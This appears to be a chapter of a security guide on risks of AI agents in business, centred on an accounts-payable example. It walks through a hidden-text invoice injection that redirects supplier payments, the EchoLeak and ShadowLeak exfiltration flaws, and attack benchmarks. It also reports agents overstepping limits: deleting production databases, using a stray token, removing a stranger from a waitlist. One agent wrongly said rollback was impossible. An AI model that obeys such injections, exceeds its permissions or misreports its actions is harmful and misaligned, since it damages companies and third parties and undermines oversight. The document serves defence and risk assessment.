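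A persistent injection outlasts the task in which it arrives. Some agents have a memory made up of notes that the harness saves after one task and adds to the prompt in later ones. Suppose an email in March leads the agent to save a false note about how a supplier wants to be paid. In April, the harness adds the note to the prompt for a legitimate invoice. A filter will find nothing wrong with the April invoice, and deleting the March email does not remove the note. Someone has to find the note, delete it and check every task that used it.

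Indirect injection is the main concern for an agent that works from a mailbox, because anyone who knows the address can send text to the model.

### From a supplier's email to a changed bank account

The accounts-payable agent described earlier had five tools, none of which could alter the supplier register. Suppose that the company adds a sixth, so that the agent can keep suppliers' details up to date. A fraudster who knows that the company buys cartons could then attempt the following:

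1. The fraudster sends an email in the packaging supplier's name with a PDF invoice. A person who opens the PDF sees an ordinary invoice. It also contains text too small or too pale to notice, which presents a change of bank account as a routine step that the agent must complete before payment.
2. The agent calls its text-extraction tool. The tool returns all the text in the file, without the size and colour that hid part of it, and the harness adds this to the prompt.
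3. The agent looks up the purchase order and the warehouse receipt. Both match the invoice, because the fraudster copied the details of a real delivery.
4. The supplier register returns the supplier's real account number. The prompt now contains two different account numbers and an instruction about which one to use.
5. If the injection works, the model responds with a call to the sixth tool and fills in the fraudster's account number. The harness confirms that the call has the right form and that the agent has permission to make it, and then carries it out.
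6. The agent prepares a payment. The clerk sees a familiar supplier and a correct amount, and releases it.

The attack can fail if the model ignores the hidden text or mentions it to the clerk, or if the company requires a person to confirm any new bank details. But there is no line of code that a programmer could fix, as they could fix a careless SQL query. The extraction tool extracted text, the register accepted a change from an authorised account, and the model responded to its prompt.

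Criminals have long sent finance clerks false notices of new bank details, and people fall for them too. An agent makes the fraud easier to repeat. Anthropic points out in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) that an attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it.

### EchoLeak and the flaw before it

The best-known enterprise case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security discovered it in 2025. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the case, calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system, meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything.

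*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack path into four parts. An outsider emailed someone in the company. Copilot had access to the organisation's internal content. The model followed instructions in the text that Copilot retrieved, including the email. Copilot could trigger a request to an outside address. In the researchers' demonstration, Copilot collected data from outside the malicious email and encoded it in a request that the attacker could observe.

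Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on the standard severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and reported no known exploitation against customers. EchoLeak therefore shows that the attack was possible in a widely used product, but it isn't a known case of data theft.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw in Copilot before EchoLeak, which a researcher disclosed to Microsoft in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link as invisible characters. If the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. A year later, EchoLeak combined the same elements but didn't need the click. The earlier fix had blocked one way of sending data out, but the model could still follow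 instructions in an email.

The same combination worked against another provider. In an attack called ShadowLeak, an email with visually hidden instructions made OpenAI's Deep Research agent search a connected Gmail inbox for sensitive data and send it to an attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the request came from the agent on the provider's side, so it might not appear in the records of the user's browser or the company's computers. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no evidence of public victims in this case either.

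### What attackers were doing in 2026

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak were researchers' demonstrations, but in 2026 evidence accumulated that other people were trying the technique too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (April 2026) found injected instructions on thousands of web pages and hosts, across all three data sources it examined. Most came from a fairly small set of recurring templates, so people were evidently reusing other people's text, though there were also many rare variants.

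In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents. The closest match to the invoice example came in October. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Barracuda, which sells email security, had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

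This evidence shows that attackers are trying, but it is much weaker on how often they succeed, because hidden text on a web page doesn't show whether any agent obeyed it. Zscaler and Barracuda also have a commercial interest in the threat. Deployers should assume that a public-facing agent will encounter injected text, but they need other evidence to estimate how often the attacks will succeed.

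### Three ways to make a model harder to fool

The first defence is to train the model to rank instructions by source. The provider's rules come first, then the deployer's, then the user's, and text in a document or tool result should have no authority of its own. OpenAI does this with adversarial training, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red keeps producing injections and training strengthens the model's resistance to them. The training also preserves the model's ability to do legitimate work, since a model that disregarded everything in an email would be useless for processing invoices.

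Testers measure a model's resistance by running a collection of attacks and counting how many it resists. On OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. Successful attacks therefore fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI has also dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models score too well on them for the results to distinguish one model from another.

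The second defence is to mark untrusted text, which a deployer can do without the provider's help. For example, the deployer can put tags around a supplier's email and tell the model that nothing between the tags is an instruction. David C reports that Microsoft found that marking made injection harder, and that even simple tags can help. The deployer can measure how much marking helps in a particular application by running the same attacks with and without it, and can run ordinary tasks both ways to check whether it affects the quality of the work. Attackers may try to imitate the closing tag, so the harness has to remove any tags that arrive in the email.

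The third defence is a filter, a separate program that examines text before the model acts on it. The crudest filters look for phrases from known attacks. They would probably catch many of the templates that *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found. David C warns against relying on such filters, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Anthropic's filters, which it calls probes, inspect the results of tool calls and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. Any filter can miss attacks or stop legitimate messages, so a supplier that quotes only the rate of missed attacks gives an incomplete result.

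None of the three works like a parameterised query, since each depends on a model or a filter judging text correctly. David C advises buyers to beware of suppliers who claim their product can "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer those who can explain how theirs reduces it.

### How often attacks still succeed

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. An attacker who fails with one email can usually send another, so the useful figure is the chance that at least one of several attempts works.

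The most widely used public test comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs competitions in which people try to hijack agents. Several model developers and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies helped build it. The version in Anthropic's card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on more than one model. A successful attack would make the agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make an unintended payment. OpenAI used a nearly identical collection of 1,810 attacks. Both companies published their results in September 2026.

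| Model | Reported by | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Anthropic | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | – | 27.0% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection but tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. Anthropic also reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions, because people tailor their attacks to the model they are attacking and targeted models do worse. This makes Anthropic's comparison fairer, but it means nobody wrote these attacks specifically for Fable 5.1.

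The success rate of attacks depends heavily on the kind of work the agent does. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in scenarios where it operated a computer through the screen. In those scenarios, 4.1% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for work through tools. An accounts-payable agent is in the safest of these groups if it calls tools and in the riskiest if it clicks through accounting software.

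OpenAI's two results for Astra show how much the measured success rate depends on the choice of attacks. If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, as in OpenAI's own test, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. On Gray Swan's collection, the figure was 8.5%. Adding to a test can also change a model's score. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, taken from the system card published with that model. Anthropic's later card gives 4.8% for the same model. Between the two cards, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. This is the most likely reason for the increase, although other test settings also changed.

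Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed much more often than fixed tests suggest. In an early demonstration in January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and new attacks developed for that model raised the rate to 81%. These figures don't describe any current model.

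Prompt injection still works against recent models. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in one coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards on. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would be almost certain to succeed long before the 200th. Attacks evidently succeeded quickly in some scenarios and repeatedly failed in others, so an average rate may be a poor guide to the risk for a particular agent.

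Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 includes a harder test of this kind. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against newer models. The table shows results with the models' extended reasoning on.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios with a success, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
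|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1, the probes cut successful attempts by 78%, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once fell by only 42%. The second figure matters more against a persistent attacker, who needs only one success. Fable 5.1 also has the lowest attack success rate on the public benchmark, yet in this test it does worse than Opus 5 and far worse than Sonnet 5. A company choosing a model for its resistance to injection could therefore reach opposite conclusions from two tests in the same document.

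Anthropic calls the Shade test deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and 200 attempts would give defenders many chances to notice. This is a fair point about an agent that a company built for its own use, but it is less reassuring about a commercial product with thousands of customers, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it in private.

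One browser test shows real progress against prompt injection, but not a solution. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and the article's title suggests that the problem may be solved there. By the usual statistical calculation, however, no successes in 129 independent trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic's later browser test reused attacks first generated against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and those attacks still succeed against newer models when additional safeguards are off. If the Opus 5 test worked the same way, its result measures how well one product with its safeguards resists attacks designed for its predecessor. OpenAI said the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

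Even a very low success rate for attacks leaves some risk when an agent reads a lot of outside text. If the accounts-payable agent receives 200 emails with injected instructions in a year, and each has a 0.1% chance of working (the single-attempt rate for Fable 5.1), the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, assuming the attempts are independent. Most companies could accept that risk for an agent that sorts mail into folders, but they probably should not for one that can redirect a supplier's payments without anyone checking. David C advises that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

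### A flaw that stays open

The earlier checklists treated a security weakness as something a company finds, repairs and records as closed. The EU expert group's question about whether anyone has staged an attack on the system fits this approach. The approach works for SQL injection, because no such weaknesses remain once programmers have replaced every pasted-together query with a parameterised one.

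A company that tests its accounts-payable agent with simulated injection attacks gets a success rate for those attacks. That rate applies only to the model version, safeguards, set of attacks and number of attempts used in the test, and the company has to measure again when any of these changes. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak and close the case, but a company that deploys an agent has to keep prompt injection open in its own risk register, with the latest success rate, the test conditions, and the name of whoever accepted what the agent could do if an attack succeeds.

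## How do agents cause damage when nobody attacks them?

In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent detects that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. A lapse would delay invoices, so the agent tries to pay for a renewal. Even if the supplier is approved and the amount is within the agent's limit, the renewal would commit the company to a new contract that nobody there decided to sign.

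An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask somebody with the authority to make it. A conventional program would stop because no rule covers renewals. An agent may infer that the renewal supports its task and go ahead. Companies use agents partly for this flexibility. The payment system approves the payment because the agent is allowed to pay this supplier this amount, but nothing checks whether the payment belongs to the agent's task.

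### Too many functions, too many permissions, too much autonomy

Excessive agency, one of the ten risks on OWASP's LLM list, has three causes, and an agent can have any one of them without the others. In the accounts-payable agent, they might look like this:

- **Too many functions.** The agent only needs to read the invoices mailbox, but the email connector that the company installed can also send and delete messages.
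- **Too many permissions.** The agent only looks up suppliers, but it logs in to the supplier register with an account that can edit every record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the similar example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only one user's.
- **Too much autonomy.** The agent releases payments itself, with no clerk to approve them.

A function is an action a tool offers to the model, while a permission is an action the underlying system allows the agent's account to take. The difference matters most for agents that can write and run code. If a company removes the tool for editing supplier records, such an agent may still be able to edit them by writing code that uses its account.

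Only the third cause applies to OpenAI's subscription example. The agent needs to be able to pay suppliers and has permission to pay this one, but it shouldn't be able to take on a new commitment without approval.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent not to proceed without approval, and a freeze on all changes to live systems was in force. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. This was possible because an agent doing development work could also access the live database. Replit's chief executive said the company had since begun to separate development and live databases automatically.

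The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. The agent also produced an apology saying it had panicked, which many headlines repeated. But a model generates such an explanation afterwards from the conversation so far, and the explanation isn't a record of what caused the deletion.

**PocketOS, April 2026.** PocketOS sells reservation and payment software to car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. To do this, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created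 the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent's request took nine seconds and removed the production database along with its backups.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing the missing bookings from payment records and emails. Railway then recovered the full database. Tom's Hardware quotes Crane confirming the recovery on 27 April, three days after the deletion.

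Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower powers. Crane wrote that it didn't. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that it did, but concedes that its website didn't make the right choice obvious. He adds that a deletion made through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while the same deletion made by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to deletions made by programs. All three causes of excessive agency are present in this case. Nobody had deliberately given the agent the token, but an agent's permissions in practice include those of every credential it can find.

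**The gym waiting list, April 2026.** An Australian man named Andrew asked an agent running on Claude through OpenClaw, an open-source harness, to book a gym class. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the agent found it could book months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew, who was fourth on a waiting list, then asked whether it could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had already removed the first person on the list as a test. Andrew told it to undo the change, but it couldn't. The gym's software checked a user's identity before adding someone to a list, but not before removing them.

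This case is less certain than the other two. The Next Web reports that the agent acted before Andrew asked about the list, while AusCERT's *Week in review* (2026) reports that the question came first, which would make the user more responsible. The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* page dates the incident to 30 April, more than three months before the press reported it. Neither the software company nor Anthropic confirmed the incident to reporters. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still took the report seriously enough to publish advice the next day. It linked the case to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves its objective but conflicts with what the user meant.

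The gym case also shows that even a company that cuts its agent's permissions to the minimum still depends on the checks in every outside system the agent uses. Andrew had given the agent ordinary access to a booking account, and the rest came from a flaw in somebody else's software.

**A law professor's files, November 2026.** *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that a University of Chicago professor asked Claude to renumber pages and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. The files were restored from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach. In all three deletion cases, the data could be recovered because a copy survived the agent's command. The person on the waiting list had no such copy and could only rejoin at the back.

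### How common are these incidents?

Some press reports of agents destroying data may be wrong. In October 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) relayed a Swedish newspaper's report that an agent had wiped the finished edit of a reality series. According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), the broadcaster, TV4, denied this and blamed human error and a failed backup. Landymore points out that TV4's explanation doesn't quite rule out AI involvement, but the case is not good evidence of an agent acting on its own.

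The security company Cyera has published a much larger count of 344 cases, 188 of which had no outside attacker. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, the security press and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out and sort the relevant cases, then reviewed the results by hand.

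These numbers are better treated as a lead than as a measurement. Cyera has a commercial interest in the problem. Its three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, and their total of 218 matches neither 188 nor 344. In its summary of the PocketOS case, Cyera says that some data was permanently lost, although Railway and Crane had both reported the recovery a month earlier. The collection also includes robotaxis that stopped in traffic, which have little to do with agents in office software. Calculating a failure rate from any count of incidents would also require knowing how many agents ran without trouble.

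Of the 137 cases that Halamish and Tokarev classify as real-world damage, 65 involved deleted data or code, and coding agents caused most of these deletions. This is plausible because coding agents can run commands directly and often work on machines where programmers have left credentials.

### How errors build up over a long task

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that every step succeeds is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. For 100 steps it is about 37%. To complete all 50 steps without an error 90% of the time, an agent would need to succeed at about 99.8% of steps, or fail at roughly one in 475.

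The steps in a real task are not independent, which can raise or lower the share of tasks completed without error. Suppose each task has 50 steps and 99% of steps succeed. If all the errors fall in a few hopeless tasks, as many as 99% of tasks could be free of errors. If no task contains more than one error, only 50% are. A deployer therefore has to measure the success rate of whole tasks, because the rate per step does not determine it.

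One reason for the dependence is that the harness adds each result to the prompt for later steps. If the accounts-payable agent confuses two suppliers with similar names, it will then read the wrong payment terms and bank account. Each later step is correct for the supplier record the agent chose, so a check on that step alone would find nothing wrong.

An agent can also make things worse while trying to repair a mistake. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warns that an agent may base further actions on a first wrong decision. Abdelwahab says that a person who makes a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going. These are practitioners' impressions, not measurements. The PocketOS deletion fits them, since it began as an attempt to fix a credential.

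However, an agent can correct itself when a test fails or it gets an error message. The Next Web cites an estimate that by 2026 AI could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours. If such a task took 500 steps, and each had an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, fewer than one attempt in 100 would succeed. Either fatal errors are much rarer than that or agents correct many of them, and probably both are true. The 60% figure is a useful warning about long tasks, but it doesn't predict how any particular agent will perform.

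### Runaway loops and their cost

An agent keeps running as long as its model keeps calling tools, unless something else stops it. For example, the accounts-payable agent might email a supplier to ask for a missing order number and get an automatic out-of-office reply. The reply doesn't contain the number, so the agent asks again. Each message is reasonable on its own, but the agent could send thousands over a weekend.

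The cost can grow much faster than the number of steps, because the harness sends the model the whole history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 10 steps processes 55,000 input tokens, and a run of 100 steps processes about 5 million. Ten times as many steps therefore cost about 92 times as much. Discounts for repeated text and harnesses that shorten the history reduce the difference, but a long loop is still expensive.

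An agent stuck in a loop can run up large bills and overload the systems it calls. Halamish and Tokarev report a coding agent that spent $4,200 in three hours by retrying the same work, and a loop that made 2.3 million requests to an outside service over one weekend. They list the second incident and two others with a bill of $47,000 each. Because the amounts are identical, the list may contain one incident more than once. The mechanism is well understood even if these examples are weak.

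### When several agents share the work

Some companies divide a task among several agents, which adds a new way for errors to spread. Suppose one agent reads invoices, another matches them to orders and a third prepares payments. If the first misreads "30 days" as "3 days", the third receives the wrong figure as fact, without the original invoice that would show the mistake.

A team of agents can also fail because no agent checks the team's combined work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where a safety goal and a business goal could not both be met. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases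 while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The test set had 100 patients, 28 with sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, that would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

The single agent was a coder. The team had a manager and eight coders. The manager split the work into eight parts, and the coders could not message each other. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the experiment with five Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times.

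With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's detection rate for sepsis cases was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The order changed on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

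Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why people in a group may fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or discover that it missed patients. When they discovered this, they were less likely to fix it and might treat it as outside their part of the work. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted fixes statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence is weaker for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

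The 84% figure needs some caution because another Claude model recorded the behaviours from the transcripts, knowing how each run had turned out. This could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The results of changing the team's structure are stronger evidence. Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two newest models. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole system and had authority to change any file.

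All the models came from one company, and the tasks forced a choice between two goals, which ordinary office work often doesn't. The teams' programs were also cheaper to run, so "less safe" here partly means that the teams favoured the business goal more. Still, the result complicates the advice that an agent should stick to its task. That advice could prevent damage like that done by the PocketOS agent, which went beyond its task, but it could also make agents more likely to leave harm in place, as the coders in the sepsis team did by staying within theirs.

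### Wrong outputs and completed actions

The earlier checklists mostly measured how often a model's output was wrong, for instance by comparing a bank's forecasts with what later happened. This works for a classifier that gives an invoice a fraud score, because a wrong score does nothing by itself.

An agent's error rate leaves out most of what determines the damage it can cause. Suppose two accounts-payable agents each make one mistake in 1,000 invoices. One prepares payments for a clerk, and the other releases them itself. Only the second can send money to the wrong account unaided. OpenAI suggests assessing an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. For the first agent, that is a prepared payment, provided the clerk actually reads it.

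An agent can also be perfectly accurate and still take the wrong action. In the subscription example, the supplier, the amount and the account number could all be correct, and the payment would pass a test that compared them with the right answers. The High-Level Expert Group on AI came closest to addressing this problem when it asked about a stop button. But a stop button helps only if somebody has time to press it, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

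## How can a company limit what a mistaken or deceived agent can do?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), OWASP and OpenAI all assume that something will eventually mislead the model, so a company has to enforce the agent's limits outside the model. David C of the NCSC estimates the worst case by asking what outsiders who can influence the model could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For example, if an agent reads strangers' emails and can make payments, the worst case is the same as letting those strangers log in to the payment system, so something other than the model needs to decide which payments the agent can make.

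A limit is outside the model if software enforces it the same way whatever the prompt contains. One example is a database account without permission to change bank details. A line in the system prompt that forbids such changes doesn't qualify, because the model may not follow it. OpenAI also sees a use for checks by a second model, which can notice ambiguous cases and recommend that a person review them. But it advises against relying on such checks alone to prevent an action that must never happen automatically.

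### Reachable surface and blast radius

OpenAI defines an agent's reachable surface as everything the agent can read or do, and everywhere it can send data. It defines the blast radius as the harm that remains possible after all enforced controls have worked.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has every fault described so far. It uses the finance team's shared login, which allows payments of up to €250,000 a day. It can edit any of the 900 supplier records, and its email connector can send and delete messages. It releases payments itself and runs on a server with open internet access. The table compares this version with one that has the controls described below.

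| | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Data it can read | The whole mailbox, all supplier records and the finance team's shared files | One email with its attachment, and the matching order, receipt and supplier record |
| Things it can change | Any email, supplier record or payment | Draft payments only |
| Places it can send data | Anywhere on the internet | The company's own finance systems and the model provider |
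| Worst result without another decision | €250,000 a day paid to a fraudster, and the finance files sent to an outsider | €40,000 a day in draft payments to accounts already in the supplier register |

The first three rows describe the reachable surface, and the last describes the largest effect the agent can complete alone. To find the blast radius after controls, the company also has to consider what happens if the clerk releases a bad draft. The company might pay an invoice twice, but it could ask for a refund because the money would go to a supplier it knows. The agent could also write the clerk a misleading note or leave real invoices unpaid. Approval doesn't reduce every kind of harm. OpenAI points out that approving an outgoing message does nothing about the sensitive records the agent has already read to write it.

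### Identity, credentials and checks at the payment system

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys, rather than log in as an existing employee, which is how many companies would begin. They also want a register of approved agents, and systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in it. A separate identity lets the company give the agent fewer permissions than an employee has and cut off the agent without locking out the employee, though the identity alone doesn't restrict anything.

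The agent also needs credentials, the passwords or tokens that prove its identity to other systems. OpenAI recommends a token for each task, which the harness exchanges for narrower credentials as it needs them. For the carton invoice, this could work as follows:

1. The email arrives, and an identity service confirms that the harness belongs to the registered accounts-payable agent. It issues a task token that names the agent, the invoice and the purpose, and that expires in an hour.
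2. The model calls the purchase-order search. A credential broker, a program that holds the company's secrets, exchanges the task token for a credential that can read purchase orders for five minutes. The harness uses this credential without putting it in the prompt, so the model cannot reveal it.
3. The model calls the payment tool, and the broker issues a credential that can create one draft payment.
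4. The payment system runs its own checks. It confirms that the credential is valid and covers this action, that the order is open, and that the amount doesn't exceed the unpaid balance. It copies the account number from the supplier register and ignores any number the agent supplies.
5. The task ends and the token expires.

The token in the PocketOS case had too broad a scope and too long a lifetime. Expiry protects against forgotten credentials like this one, but if the token had been issued a minute before the deletion, only a narrower scope would have prevented it.

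The fourth step is the most important. OpenAI advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, and to remember that a valid credential doesn't authorise everything the agent might do with it. The harness can check calls too, but an agent that can run code may reach the payment system without using the harness's tools. The payment system receives every request, whichever program sends it. The check has to run on every call, because what the agent is doing can change after the task starts.

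This check would also stop the subscription renewal in OpenAI's example. A payment system that requires an open purchase order would reject the payment because nobody had ordered a renewal, so the agent would have to ask a person.

### Isolation and network access

A company can isolate an agent by running it in a container, a closed-off environment that holds only the files for the current task, and deleting the container afterwards. Code that the agent writes can then damage only that environment. OpenAI warns buyers not to assume that a harness isolates the agent, because isolation depends on where and how the harness runs.

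Network rules matter more for an agent that mostly reads. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both needed a request to an address the attacker controlled. If the agent can contact only the finance systems and the model provider, it has no direct way to send stolen data to an attacker. Data can still leak through an approved destination. For example, an agent that can reach the company's mail server and has permission to send could email the data to anyone.

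A company can apply these rules only to machines it runs, so they would not have stopped ShadowLeak, which ran on OpenAI's servers. A company using a provider-hosted agent should ask which destinations the provider blocks and whether customers can block more.

### Human approval, and whether people read what they approve

Some actions need a person's decision because no rule can tell a good case from a bad one. For example, a request to change a supplier's bank details could be fraud, but honest suppliers also change banks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

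The security of an approval depends as much on what the person approves as on who approves it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares two approval designs in which a user named Alice approves an email reply and the agent has also read a malicious email. In one, Alice's approval permits the next use of the sending tool. The model can then follow the malicious email first and use her approval to send out her private data, even though she read everything she was shown. That call uses up the approval, so the system blocks her real reply.

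If a user approves the exact contents of a message, the system blocks any call that differs from what she saw. Dongol proves that this kind of approval leaks nothing extra to an attacker who sees only the messages, though an attacker who can also time them may learn whether the private data equals the approved reply. For payments, the clerk should approve a particular amount, account and invoice, and the payment system should refuse anything else. Approving only the use of the payment tool is much weaker.

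Exact approval fails if the clerk doesn't read the request. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. The paper offers no measurements, so the size of the effect for agents remains unclear, but the concern is reasonable. Suppose the accounts-payable agent prepares 1,000 payments a month and one in 10,000 is fraudulent. A clerk who checks them all will come across about one fraud every ten months, among thousands of good payments.

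The company can respond by asking the clerk to make fewer decisions. It might use fixed rules to approve payments that match an order and a receipt and go to an account that hasn't changed recently. If 2% of payments fail one of these tests, the clerk has 20 cases a month to examine properly. For each, OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. The company can also insert test requests with deliberate errors and count how many the clerk catches. This would provide evidence that the published guidance lacks. If the clerk misses half of the errors, approval shouldn't be the only control on anything expensive.

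### Spending limits and actions that can be undone

The accounts-payable agent needs a cap on the total value of its payments per day as well as a limit on each payment, because 100 payments with a ceiling of €5,000 each can add up to €500,000. It also needs a cap on the number of calls, which would stop the loop of emails to a supplier's automatic reply. The systems that carry out the payments and calls should track these totals, since a deceived agent could misreport them.

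A company can also delay the permanent part of some actions. It can send deleted files to a folder that the agent cannot empty, and hold the first payment to a supplier's new bank account for two days while someone phones the supplier to confirm it. Railway's delay on deletions works the same way. Backups have to be kept where the agent cannot reach them, unlike PocketOS's own backups. A data leak cannot be reversed like this, so the company has to prevent it by controlling what the agent can read and send.

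### Dropping privileges when the agent reads outside text

With all the controls so far, the same model still reads untrusted text and chooses actions. A company can instead design the agent so that untrusted text cannot determine which action the agent takes.

David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The rule came out of a discussion between Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an agent that has read a supplier's email may submit an invoice on the supplier's behalf and ask whether it has been paid, because the supplier may do both, but it may not edit the supplier register.

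Dongol proves a guarantee for a strict version of this rule. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the software revokes every tool that an injection could use, and it doesn't restore them during the task. Dongol compares this agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and controls but a model that never obeys injected text. Under the rule, an injection discloses nothing that the imaginary agent wouldn't also disclose. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, verified the result.

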